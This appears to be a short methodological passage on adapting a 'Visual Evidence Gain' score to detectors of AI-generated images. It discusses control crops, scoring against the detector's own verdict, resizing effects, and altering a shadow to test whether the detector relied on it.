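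Visual Evidence Gain would need a different control if applied to a detector. A random crop of a V* photo usually contains nothing about the glove, but if an image generator made the whole street scene, a random crop of pavement also contains generated pixels. That crop might support the verdict "AI-generated" as strongly as the close-up of the shadow does, in which case the score would be near zero even if the detector had relied on the close-up. A similar crop from a genuine photo would be a better control. For a real photo with one altered area, the control could be a crop from the unaltered part.

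The score should also be measured against the detector's own verdict rather than the correct answer. If a close-up of a normal shadow leads the detector to call a genuine photo fake, an explanation that cites the shadow has identified the cause. That crop would have a positive score when measured against the detector's verdict, but a negative one when measured against the correct answer.

Enlarging a crop makes a shadow easier to inspect, but it also changes the fine pixel patterns that some detectors use. A detector might respond to the resizing rather than to the shadow, so the control crop should be enlarged in exactly the same way.

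Even a well-designed swap leaves the bollard's shadow in the original photo. To test whether the detector relied on the shadow at all, a researcher would also have to alter the shadow in the photo and take the crop from the altered version. If the verdict stays the same when only the crop is swapped but changes when the shadow is altered in both the photo and the crop, the detector probably used the shadow but didn't need the crop.
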